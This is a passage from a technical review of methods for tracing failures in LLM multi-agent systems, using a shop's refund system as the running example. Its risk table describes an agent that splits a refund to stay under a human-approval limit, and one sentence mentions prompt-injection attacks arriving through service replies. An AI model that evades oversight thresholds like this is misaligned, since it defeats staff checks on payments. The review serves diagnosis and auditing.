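| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | No | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| DCFA | Average of six models | Yes | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The differences between recent methods are less certain than they appear in the table. EMFA beats the best earlier method by 3.45 percentage points on the long logs, or two logs out of 58. When Liao and colleagues ran EMFA on three other models, it found the step in 25–29% of the long logs.

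A better model alone seems to help little. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) directly asked models of many sizes to trace failures and found no steady improvement with size. How the method organises the evidence matters more. With GPT-5, DCFA found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 15.9% when GPT-5 read the whole log at once. DCFA took about 300 seconds and 32,000 tokens per log, compared with 15 seconds and 6,000 tokens for reading the whole log.

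A much larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the uncertainty about labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers planted an error in each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks, and the agent, step and type of each planted error are known. But planted errors may differ from natural ones, and the dataset leaves out errors that later agents repaired. Since agents' behaviour varies from run to run, some of the runs might also have failed without the planted error. The runs average only 7.5 steps, so they are a weak test of whether a method can find an error in a long trace.

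LongRCA Bench tests this on 1,140 runs that failed naturally, with an average of 156 recorded steps. At least half continued for 48 steps or more after the error, and 28% continued for more than 100. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later agents repeatedly checked the plan and corrected a different mistake in the budget, but the hotel price remained wrong.

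Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods on these runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The best found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, while their own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1%. RCTA summarises the log in segments to find suspicious steps, retrieves the original text of those steps and any instructions that preceded them, and judges whether the error was already in the instructions. Newer and stronger models still miss most errors. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the step 30% of the time with RCTA and 17% of the time when it read the whole log instead.

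RCTA named the responsible role in 51.1% of all 1,140 runs. This sounds similar to the early Who&When result, but the two can't be compared because the datasets contain different systems and tasks. A better comparison is with a simple guess on the same runs. Someone who always named the most frequently responsible role in each of the dataset's five sources would be right 40.3% of the time. The five existing methods scored between 19.0% and 27.5%, so all of them did worse than this guess. (The guess has an advantage, because it uses the frequencies in the test set itself.)

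### Following an error through a dependency graph

A log lists steps in order, but a step may depend on something that happened much earlier and have nothing to do with the step just before it. Dependency-graph methods try to recover these connections. EMFA works in five stages, which would apply to the late kettle refund as follows:

1. **Find where the failure becomes visible.** EMFA derives the requirements from the task itself and looks for the final answer near the end of the log. In the refund system, this is the $40 payment at step 7.
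2. **Turn the log into a graph.** A language model draws an arrow from one step to another if the second uses information that the first produced. The arrows run from the retrieved rule (step 2) to the summary (3), the decision (4), the approval (6) and the payment (7). Another arrow runs from the current rules (5) to the approval.
3. **Trace backwards, then forwards.** EMFA follows the arrows back from the failure and drops steps that have no connection to it. It then goes through the remaining steps in order and marks where an error enters, passes on, changes or disappears. Here the error enters at step 2 and passes through steps 3 and 4 to step 6. EMFA also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful action.
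4. **Choose candidates.** The model picks at most two steps from the chain of errors and two from the loops. For the refund, it might choose steps 2 and 6.
5. **Test each candidate.** The model judges whether a small correction at that step would have prevented the failure. Correcting either step would, so EMFA chooses step 2, where the error entered.

DCFA applies a stricter rule, drawing an arrow from one step to another only if the first came before the second, the second would not have happened without the first, and the first was enough to bring about the second. After an initial guess, DCFA follows the arrows in both directions to look for a neighbouring step whose correction would improve the result more.

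Both methods select the origin of an error because they are designed to match the labels in Who&When. A team that wants to know which check should have caught the mistake would have to change how the final choice is made. The graphs also depend on a model's reading of the log. If the model misses the arrow from step 2 to step 3, it can't trace the error back to the policy-lookup agent. Even the test in the last stage is only the model's prediction, since neither method reruns the system.

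Liao and colleagues removed parts of EMFA to see which ones matter. Without the chain of errors, step accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.8% to 1.7%. Without the loops, it fell only to 31.0% on the long logs, but from 50.0% to 33.3% on the short logs.

### How much full traces help

Who&When logs contain what each agent produced, but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of these logs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from outputs alone. They built a dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems, and recorded the full input to every model call. They hid parts of the traces and measured how often GPT-4o could still find the cause. GPT-4o had the task's correct answer and could look up individual steps instead of reading everything at once.

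| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's description and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain in step accuracy, which is a relative figure equal to 13 percentage points. Even with full traces, the model missed the step in 70% of runs. When it was not given the correct answer, its accuracy on full traces fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step.

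The records need to include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs, because one agent's output may not be what the next agent receives. Suppose the policy-lookup agent's summary ends with the exception for replacements, but the harness cuts off the end of the message to save space. In a log of outputs alone, the decision agent seems to have ignored the exception. The full trace shows that the agent never received the exception, so the developer should repair the harness.

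Errors near the start of a run are especially hard to find in some systems. In Magentic-One, the step containing the error was found in 8% of runs when it fell in the first third of the trace and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may become visible only after later work has failed, while late mistakes often leave a clear contradiction or a tool error nearby.

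### What a system has to record

The TraceElephant results support recording inputs and settings as well as outputs. Other records are needed to trace failures described earlier, such as two runs reading the same case file before either records a refund.

| Record | What it should contain | Question it answers in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact prompt, messages and history that each model call received | Did the decision agent receive the exception? |
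| Versions | The model, prompts, tools, harness and refund rules in use | Did the policy-lookup agent search last year's rules? |
| Tool results | The tool's name, the values sent, the full reply and whether the call succeeded | Did the search return the wrong rule, or did the agent choose it from several results? |
| Memory reads and writes | Each entry, its version, and the run and component that used it | Which run had recorded a refund when the other checked? |
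| Timing | When each operation began and ended, on a common clock | Did the second payment start before the first was recorded? |

Chen and colleagues did not measure the separate effects of recording memory and timing. They also assume that one component acts at a time, so a single list of steps is enough for each trace. A system with parallel runs needs an identifier for each run and a way to connect operations on shared data.

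Developers can collect much of these records without rewriting the agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the model, where it copied every request and reply. Such a program captures tool results only if they pass through it, so a payment that the bank later reverses would still look successful unless the shop also had the bank's record.

Full inputs can also contain customers' names, addresses and private messages. Chen and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive fields or replacing them with hashes, which are codes calculated from the text. An investigator can compare hashes to check whether two agents received the same summary, but cannot tell from them whether the summary contained the exception. A shop that hashes its summaries would therefore need to keep the originals under restricted access.

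### Tracing errors through a pipeline of known answers

Tracing a failure to a component is easier when each agent gives an answer that software can mark right or wrong. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) studied a chain of three agents answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question after reading the proposal, and a critic reviews the result. The software records all three answers and attributes the failure to the earliest agent whose mistake was never corrected.

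| Planner | Executor | Critic | Agent to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Executor |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Critic |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Planner |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | None, because the critic repaired the mistake |

The same records show how often an agent repairs a wrong answer or spoils a right one. As an executor, Claude repaired answers in 10.0% of cases and spoiled them in 0.25%. As a critic, it repaired them in 3.0% and spoiled them in 1.9%, so a model that works well in one role may be less useful in another.

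Barrak concludes that most failures begin with the planner, but this result is partly due to the rule for assigning blame. If a question is too hard for all three agents, the rule attributes the failure to the planner, although a different planner might not have helped. A wrong first answer also doesn't necessarily cause a failure. With GPT-4o as planner, 213 of 526 first answers on a set of exam questions were wrong, but Barrak's accuracy figures imply that only about 84 final answers were, so later agents must have corrected at least 129.

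The study also compared this traceable pipeline with a simpler one that passed answers along without structured handoffs. For three Claude agents, accuracy on programming questions rose from 61.4% in the simpler pipeline to 97.6% in the traceable one, but accuracy on logic questions did not improve. The traceable pipeline also checked each agent's output and required a consistent format, so the programming gain doesn't show that keeping records improves accuracy. The traceable pipelines cost about two to three times as much as a single model.

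The refund system's decisions can be marked in this way because staff can determine the right amount for each request. The policy summary is harder to mark because many summaries would be acceptable, so staff would first have to list the facts that each summary must contain, as they do for handoff tests. The method also needs the correct answer, which the shop may not have when a customer complains.

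### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about which step caused a failure, even when they can read the whole trace. In LongRCA Bench, 294 runs had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators named the same role 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers removed runs where the cause of failure remained unclear.

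TraceElephant's three annotators agreed more often. Chen and colleagues report an initial Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component responsible and 0.64 for the step. Like the kappa in the MAST study, alpha measures agreement beyond chance. In Who&When, the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

A method can therefore miss the official label without being wrong. If one careful person chooses step 2 for the late refund and another chooses step 6, a benchmark that keeps only step 2 will mark step 6 as wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead combines several annotators' judgements and grades the reasons a model gives. The shop could ask two people to label a sample of failures before it relies on an automated method. If they often disagree, it should first write clearer rules about which mistakes each agent is supposed to catch.

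### Several errors in one run

Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure. Suppose the intake agent also writes that the kettle arrived 10 days ago instead of 40. If only the date is corrected, the refund still goes through, because 40 days is within last year's 60-day limit. If only the rule is corrected, it also goes through, because 10 days is within the current 30-day limit. Either mistake is enough to cause the failure, so neither meets the definition of a decisive error.

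For such cases, Wang, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. DCFA estimates this by correcting the steps in order and measuring how much each correction further reduces the failure. In the refund example, correcting the date at step 1 changes nothing, and correcting the rule at step 2 as well makes the run succeed. DCFA therefore attributes the whole failure to the rule, but it would have attributed it to the date if the policy-lookup agent had worked first.

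The choice is clearer in one of their real examples, where agents had to find a missing character in a short program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on at step 9. At step 12, another agent made up a solution based on them. The researchers blame step 12 because correcting it would help most, but they count steps 8 and 9 as contributing errors.

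*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows an answer to name several steps, including every error that contributed to the failure and that no agent later corrected. For the refund, the answer would include both the wrong date and the wrong rule, so the shop would know it has two faults to repair.

### When the handoff is at fault

When an error passes between agents, LongRCA Bench treats the instruction as the responsible step if it already contained the error and the recipient carried it out. The recipient's step counts only if the recipient departs from the instruction or adds an error of its own. In 41 of a group of 80 runs with recorded handoffs, the error began in the handoff instruction. A log that omitted the instructions would therefore have hidden the origin of about half of these failures. The share may differ elsewhere, since these runs all used a similar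 workflow for software tasks.

This rule still requires one side to have made a mistake. In the earlier example of a payments tool that counts in cents, the agent followed its instructions, which gave amounts in dollars, and the tool followed its specification. The fault is in the interface, because nobody made sure that the two sides used the same unit. A benchmark whose answers must name one agent and one step cannot record this fault. In its own failure reports, the shop can add "interface" as a possible answer and record what each side assumed.

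Omissions are even harder to label. In the earlier example, the intake form has no field for replacements, so the log contains no faulty message to identify as the cause.

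## What does re-running a failed task reveal about its cause?

Methods that rely on records of a failed run can only predict whether a correction would have prevented the failure. Counterfactual replay tests that prediction by making the correction at the suspected step and running the system again from there.

Take the $40 refund that the shop paid 40 days after delivery because the policy-lookup agent had retrieved last year's 60-day limit at step 2. A replay of that run has four stages:

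1. **Restore the run** to the moment before step 2. The intake agent has filled in the form, but no agent has searched the rules yet.
2. **Change one step.** The tester replaces last year's rule with the current one, which allows 30 days.
3. **Run the rest.** The policy-lookup agent writes a new summary, and the decision and checking agents act on it.
4. **Compare the outcomes.** Suppose the system now refuses the refund, but usually pays it when the tester restores the same point and changes nothing. Retrieving the old rule then made a difference to the result.

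### Restoring the run

To re-run a task from a chosen step, a tester can load a saved copy of the system's state, or restart the system and feed it recorded results until it reaches that step. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, a tool that does the latter. During the original run, SymTrace records every request to a model or tool and the reply. During the replay, it compares each request with the record, returning the recorded reply if they match and stopping if they differ. At the chosen step, the tester makes the change and the agents run live from there.

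The restored state has to include more than the conversation.

| What to restore | What could go wrong in the refund system |
|---|---|
| Message history | The decision agent lacks the form and asks for it again |
| Memory and files | The case file still lists the original refund, so the agents refuse a second one and the correction seems to work |
| Tool state | The test copy of the payments tool rejects the refund as a duplicate |
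| Versions | The shop has since deleted last year's rule, so even an unchanged rerun succeeds |
| Random-number sequence | A simulated search times out at a different moment |

The position in the random number sequence is easy to overlook when saving a system's state for a re-run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but then behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched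 the original run.

Five copies of each state had agreed with one another in all 24 cases, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. However, the final score never changed, and the experiment doesn't show how much such differences would affect a model-controlled agent.

Some things can't be restored. The shop can't unsend a payment, so it has to replay the run with a test copy of the payments tool. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, also list hidden state and external services that change. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request the first time but rejected it during the replay. With agents that operate a computer screen, the timing of the interface can make a replay diverge from the original run, so *Lost in Recovery* (2026) retries up to three times. If a supplier has withdrawn the model, the shop can't run the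 same agents again.

A run may not repeat its failure, even when its earlier state is restored well. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent frameworks. Restarting the whole task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, while replaying it from the suspected step did so 81% of the time. Most replays could reuse only two or three recorded steps because the suspected step came early. When they reused at least nine, the advantage over a full rerun grew from about 10 percentage points to 26.

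### Successes that happen by chance

Suppose a tester corrects a misspelt customer name, which has nothing to do with the refund, and runs the rest of the task five times. If an unchanged rerun succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of the five succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A tester who treats any success as proof would blame the spelling mistake two times out of three.

Luan and colleagues found that rerunning a task could turn failure into success or success into failure. Up to three full reruns, with no information about what had gone wrong, turned 6.9% of the failures into successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed.

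A rerun may succeed even though the original fault remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the agents couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages. On a rerun, the grader accepted the system's answer of 30%, although the system still had no records and acknowledged that it had relied on general historical patterns.

The remedy is a control, a set of reruns from the same restored state with nothing changed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use one in a simulated back office where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They restore a failed run, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract its success rate. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but failed the final check because of a missing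 or incomplete email. Different models proposed these changes:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

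Without the control, the different refund would have looked useless, though it was probably harmful. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) also uses paired runs from the same state because an overall success rate can hide runs that an intervention made worse.

The control has to start at the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery can differ from one step to another. Across the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, repeating the agent's original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. When the researchers selected these failures, restarting them just before the first irreversible action had led to success only 3.5% of the time. Part of this gap exists because they chose runs that rarely recovered from that point.

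Five runs of each kind can detect only large effects. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 20% one takes about 80 runs with the correction and 80 without it, by the formula used earlier to compare two versions of the refund system. Distinguishing 80% from 20% takes only about seven of each, although the formula is rough for such small numbers.

### Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts when one step changes. A tester can force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch models. To find the cause of a failure, the method lets the agent take a step again, without any correction, and runs the rest of the task many times.

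Re-running a step also re-runs every later step, which can make steps that didn't cause the failure look important. In the late refund example, suppose the policy-lookup agent retrieves last year's rule half of the time. When it does, the checking agent accepts the resulting decision 60% of the time. All other steps always give the same result.

| Where the rerun starts | Chance that the shop pays | Reduction from the failed run |
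|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (form) or step 2 (search) | 30% | 70 points |
| Steps 3 to 6 (summary to final check) | 60% | 40 points |
| Step 7 (payment) | 100% | 0 points |

Step 1 shows a 70-point effect even though the intake agent filled in the form correctly, because restarting there also re-runs the policy-lookup agent, which may then find the right rule. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which is the last point where re-running could still make the task succeed. Here that is step 6, where the checking agent accepted the decision, whereas the decisive-error definition from the previous section would select step 2.

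The differences between rows show that both steps contributed. The chance of a wrong payment rises from 30% to 60% once the agent has retrieved the old rule, and to 100% once the checking agent has accepted the decision.

Shah tested the method only on two small artificial models with known causes. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the method correctly identified that step. This confirms that the calculation works, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on real agents with dozens of steps. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

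CausalFlow, by contrast, looks for a correction that works. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a model for *K* small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success:

CRS(*s*ᵢ) = 1 if any of the *K* corrected runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise

CRS stands for "causal responsibility score". With *K* = 3, the researchers repaired 555 of 1,299 failed single-agent runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks.

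The definition doesn't include rerunning the task unchanged, so it can't distinguish a good correction from a lucky second attempt. If every rerun had an independent 20% chance of success, trying three useless corrections at each of ten steps would make at least one step look responsible 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.8³⁰). This problem is smaller when software can recalculate the result without calling a model again.

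The 42.7% has other limitations. On the two benchmarks that required web searches, Bonagiri and colleagues had a model predict whether each correction would work rather than running the task again. They checked 30 repairs on each by hand and confirmed about 91% on one and 86% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections could see the task's correct answer, and withholding it lowered the result by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks and 6 on the other. On school mathematics, the detailed logs required by the method lowered the agent's initial accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

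*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's guess about which step caused a multi-agent system to fail, edits the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent, and resumes the run from that point. This turned 18% of the failures into successes on one benchmark and 28% on another, and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the guesses. A run that still fails counts against a guess only if the agents carried out the new instruction.

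### Joint causes and Shapley values

Changing one step at a time can miss a cause. The earlier refund example had two errors, a wrong delivery date and the use of last year's rule, and the shop refuses the refund only if the tester corrects both.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit for a joint result. Let *v*(*S*) be the success rate after correcting a set of steps *S*, and let *N* be the set of all *n* steps. The Shapley value of step *i* is

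φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* that leaves out step *i*. This is the same as correcting the steps one by one in every possible order and averaging how much each correction adds. Here the date and the rule can be corrected in two orders, and in both, the second correction adds the whole improvement. Each error therefore has a value of one half.

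But the values are also one half each when either correction alone is enough. In the original late refund, where the date was right, the run succeeds if the policy-lookup agent finds the current rule or if the checking agent rejects the decision, so whichever correction comes first adds the whole improvement. A developer who sees two values of one half can't tell whether both repairs are needed or just one.

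Shah tested Shapley values on a failure that happened only if two steps both went wrong. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The true total was 0.91 rather than 1 because the two mistakes sometimes recurred when both steps ran again.

Exact Shapley values quickly become expensive, because *n* steps have 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections. The seven steps of the late refund have 128 sets, which would cost about $307 to test at 20 runs per set and 12 cents per run. Twenty steps would have more than a million sets. Causal Agent Replay reduces the cost by sampling only some of the orders, which makes the values less precise.

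Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, look for minimal repairs instead. A repair is minimal if correcting all its steps makes the run succeed but correcting only some of them does not. The "minimal repair family" is the list of all such repairs up to a chosen size. For the refund with two errors, the list contains one two-step repair, {date, rule}. For the original late refund, it includes two separate repairs, {search} and {final check}. A developer can tell from the list whether the corrections are alternatives or must be made together.

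To reduce the number of replays, Li and colleagues use a graph of how messages depend on one another to rule out those that can't have affected the failure. They test the rest one at a time, then test pairs that don't include a message whose correction alone fixed the failure. In 90 artificial cases, this found every minimal repair with an average of 25 replays. Testing all single messages and pairs took 56, and computing exact Shapley values took 3,285. Testing messages only one at a time found none of the repairs that needed two corrections. The method also found every repair in 24 cases with four agents built on a small language model.

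These tests gave the method advantages that the shop might not have. The researchers supplied a complete dependency graph and a correct replacement for each corrupted message. When they hid 10% of the graph's connections, the share of cases with a complete and correct list fell from 100% to 55%.

The method also tests a pair only if neither message depends on the other. In the refund system, the form with the wrong date goes to the policy-lookup agent, so the method would skip the pair that solves the problem. The method found no repair in any of the 30 test cases of this type. The shop could instead test the unchanged run, each of its seven steps alone, and all 21 pairs of steps. At 20 runs each, that is 580 runs and costs about $70.

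### A proposed standard of evidence

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with a control run, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with only that part of its history changed. They also want researchers to report how often a restored run agrees with a separately executed reference run, a measurement they call a "replay certificate". None of the replay methods they examined, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, reported one.

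One of the researchers' own analyses illustrates the danger of relying on finished traces. In a collection of attacks on agents, 85% of the unsafe actions followed malicious content in a reply from an online service, but 85% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure doesn't show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether service replies were more dangerous than local files.

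The proposal is harder to follow when the agents use a model on a supplier's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent four pairs of identical requests to one such model, with the same random seed, and the two replies differed in every pair. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Users of hosted models would therefore usually have to compare success rates over many runs instead of relying on an exact replay.

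That can be expensive. Pakhomov and Nijkamp outline a study, not yet carried out, that would take about 6,900 runs for one model: three runs from each of 288 saved states, for each of eight versions of an agent's history. It could detect differences of 8 to 10 percentage points. The shop needs fewer runs. Even 160 runs to test one suspected cause would cost at most about $19 at 12 cents each, or $800 at $5 each. Spending $800 is hard to justify for a single $40 mistake but reasonable for a fault that recurs every day.

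The standard also allows researchers to save work by using a method that doesn't replay every failure, if they have checked its accuracy on a representative sample that they did replay. The shop could replay 50 failures and compare the results with those of a log-based method. It could then use the log-based method on the remaining failures and report how often the two methods agreed on the first 50.

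Changing only what an agent has read can also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose the tester restores the late-refund run to the point just after the payment and replaces the old rule in the agents' history with the current one. The agents now have a 30-day limit and a payment record that contradicts it. To measure the full effect of retrieving the old rule, the tester must restore the run to the point before step 2, as in the original example. The proposal is sound as a rule about causal claims, but it does not yet include evidence that following it leads developers to better repairs.

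### Cause, fault and the best place for a repair

A replay shows that changing a step changes the outcome, but not that the component that performed it did anything wrong or that developers should repair that component. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can make the run succeed. Their score counts either correction as a success, so a model can score high without finding where the failure began.

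The late refund shows how these questions can have different answers.

| Event | Would a change prevent the wrong payment? | Did the component break its instructions? | Is it a good place for a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks after 40 days | Yes, if the customer had asked sooner or not at all | No | No |
| The policy-lookup agent retrieves last year's rule | Yes | Yes, if its instructions were to use the current rules | Yes, the shop can remove old rules from the search |
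| The decision agent approves $40 | Yes | No, it followed the summary | Probably not |
| The checking agent accepts the decision | Yes | Yes, it had the current rules | Yes, but it may still miss some errors |
| The payments tool sends $40 | Yes | No, it carried out a valid request | Yes, if it can check the delivery date |

Deciding which component was at fault requires a standard for what each one should have done. In a run that Ma and colleagues examined, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A better instruction might have made the run succeed, but that doesn't make the browsing agent's response correct.

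Agreeing about where a run went wrong is also different from being able to repair it. In ReplayRCA, GPT-6 Astra most often chose the step that the other models favoured, but ranked eighth of 13 for the effect of its corrections. The ranking is imprecise because no difference between models was significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Corrections by the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and some failures may need more than the single correction the test allows.

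Noticing and correcting an error before the payment is harder than choosing a repair afterwards. Canale and Soulis also asked models to supervise the same failing runs step by step, without telling them how the runs ended. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised success by 45 points when it knew the run had failed, but by 31 when it had to intervene live. When supervising live, it often intervened early by making the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference between them.

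Information about the failure can make a repair much more effective. In Luan and colleagues' tests, a method that looked for suspicious steps and gave advice about the apparent problem repaired 20.2% of failures with one intervention. Intervening at a random step without that information repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.3%. The researchers changed the location and the advice together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

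A successful replay doesn't fix the search tool, because the tester only replaced last year's rule by hand in a single run. The shop still has to change the search so that it returns the current rule, then test it on other requests, including valid claims that a stricter system might refuse.

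## How should a system be audited when different parties own its parts?

Suppose the shop owns the refund rules, the harness and the prompts for its four agents. One company supplies the model for all four agents, another runs the search tool for the policy-lookup agent, and a third runs the payments tool. An auditor who wants to know whether customers receive the right refunds needs evidence from all four companies. The shop can hand over its own prompts and traces, but it can't make the model supplier open its records. The companies' products also have to work together, and the contracts may not make anyone responsible for testing that.

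### What published audits cover

Few published audits deal with this problem. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched the literature in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that examined how the parts of an AI system work together or with their surroundings. They sort the points of connection into three "integration sites".

| Integration site | Example from the review | Example in the refund system |
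|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors | Whether the delivery date reaches the policy-lookup agent unchanged |
| Between a system and its environment | How doctors use the system's recommendations when they decide whom to treat first | Whether staff read a case before they approve a large refund |
| Between systems | How a commercial language model's summaries affect a separate model that predicts patients' risks | Whether an update to the supplier's model changes the shop's decisions |

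The documents covered connections between systems least well. They usually assessed the model supplier's risks and the user company's risks separately, and the two companies rarely worked together to trace a problem from one to the other.

Most of the documents (65.5%, or 38 of 58) propose or conceptualize a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. They assess 33 different qualities, most often technical performance, which appears in 69% of them. Davis and colleagues identify three qualities that specifically concern integration, and all three are rare:

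- Compatibility, or whether the connections between parts work as intended, appears in six documents (10.3%). One audit checked that software versions matched.
- Completeness, or whether a process contains every part it needs, appears in five (8.6%).
- Oversight, or whether it is clear who has the authority to decide, appears in four (6.9%).

These figures describe published research, and companies may do more than they publish. The review also left out ISO and IEEE standards. Only 29.3% of the documents concern general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, so the review provides little evidence about agents.

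Davis and colleagues compare these audits with those in aerospace, where auditors are independent, follow a traceable procedure under a recognised standard, and test for system-level faults with system-level evidence. Most of the AI audits lacked an independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The researchers consider the requirement for system-level evidence met because they selected documents that looked beyond the model, but some of those documents still relied on model-level measures. One described its subject as systems that classify skin cancer but reported only figures such as the model's sensitivity, the share of real cancers it detects.

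### A method for systems under one owner

With support from the Australian government, the Gradient Institute published a more practical guide, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). It describes six ways groups of agents fail. The table applies them to the refund system.

| Failure mode | Example in the refund system | How an auditor could look for it |
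|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | The intake agent misreads a price and the other agents rely on it | Plant one wrong price and measure the final loss |
| Communication failure | The policy-lookup agent writes "eligible" to mean "may qualify", and the decision agent takes it as "must be paid" | Search the messages for ambiguous terms |
| Monoculture collapse | All four agents run on one model and misread the same phrase | Give every agent the same unusual cases and compare the answers |
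| Conformity bias | The decision agent drops a correct refusal because the checking agent objects | Send it false objections and count how often it gives in |
| Deficient theory of mind | The intake agent leaves out a remark about a replacement because it doesn't allow for what the next agent needs | Have each agent predict what the next one will do, then compare |
| Mixed motives | An agent with a target for fast refunds splits a $180 refund into two of $90, because staff must approve anything above $100 | Look for several payments on one order, each just below the limit |

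Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each riskier for the organisation than the last. The shop could start with simulated customers, then use realistic copies of its databases and a payments tool that moves no money. Next it could pilot the system on 50 real requests a day, with staff approving every payment, and finally let it handle all requests under monitoring. If the results of two stages disagree, the shop should find out why before it continues. A pilot that finds no problems can also mislead, because the extra human attention may hide problems that appear once staff stop checking every case.

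Simulations are useful for finding failures but poor at predicting how often they will happen. Simulations tend to be shorter than real work, offer agents fewer tools and use tidier inputs. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. A rate of 0.5% and a factor of 3 would give an estimate of 1.5% in operation. They advise using a larger factor when there is less reason to trust the simulation, but don't provide a way to calculate it.

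The method also fails when a simulation produces no failures, because three times zero is zero. The shop could instead multiply the highest failure rate that is plausible given the results. After 300 failure-free runs, that rate is about 1%, so a factor of 3 gives 3%.

The guide assumes that one organisation controls how all the agents are configured and deployed. The shop controls its four agents but not updates to the model, the search tool or the payments tool. The guide also doesn't cover how severe a failure would be or what to do about it, since both depend on how the system is used.

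### Finding hazards before testing

An auditor can't test everything, so the tests should focus on the events that would cause the most harm. Safety engineers have several methods for identifying these events. One of them, the fault tree, starts with an unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" where several must occur together and "or" where any one is enough.

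A customer receives both a replacement kettle and a refund if the decision agent approves the refund and the checking agent accepts that decision. Suppose the decision agent wrongly approves 5% of these refund requests, and the checking agent missed 10% of wrong approvals when the shop tested it separately. If the two mistakes were independent, the customer would receive both in 0.5% of these cases.

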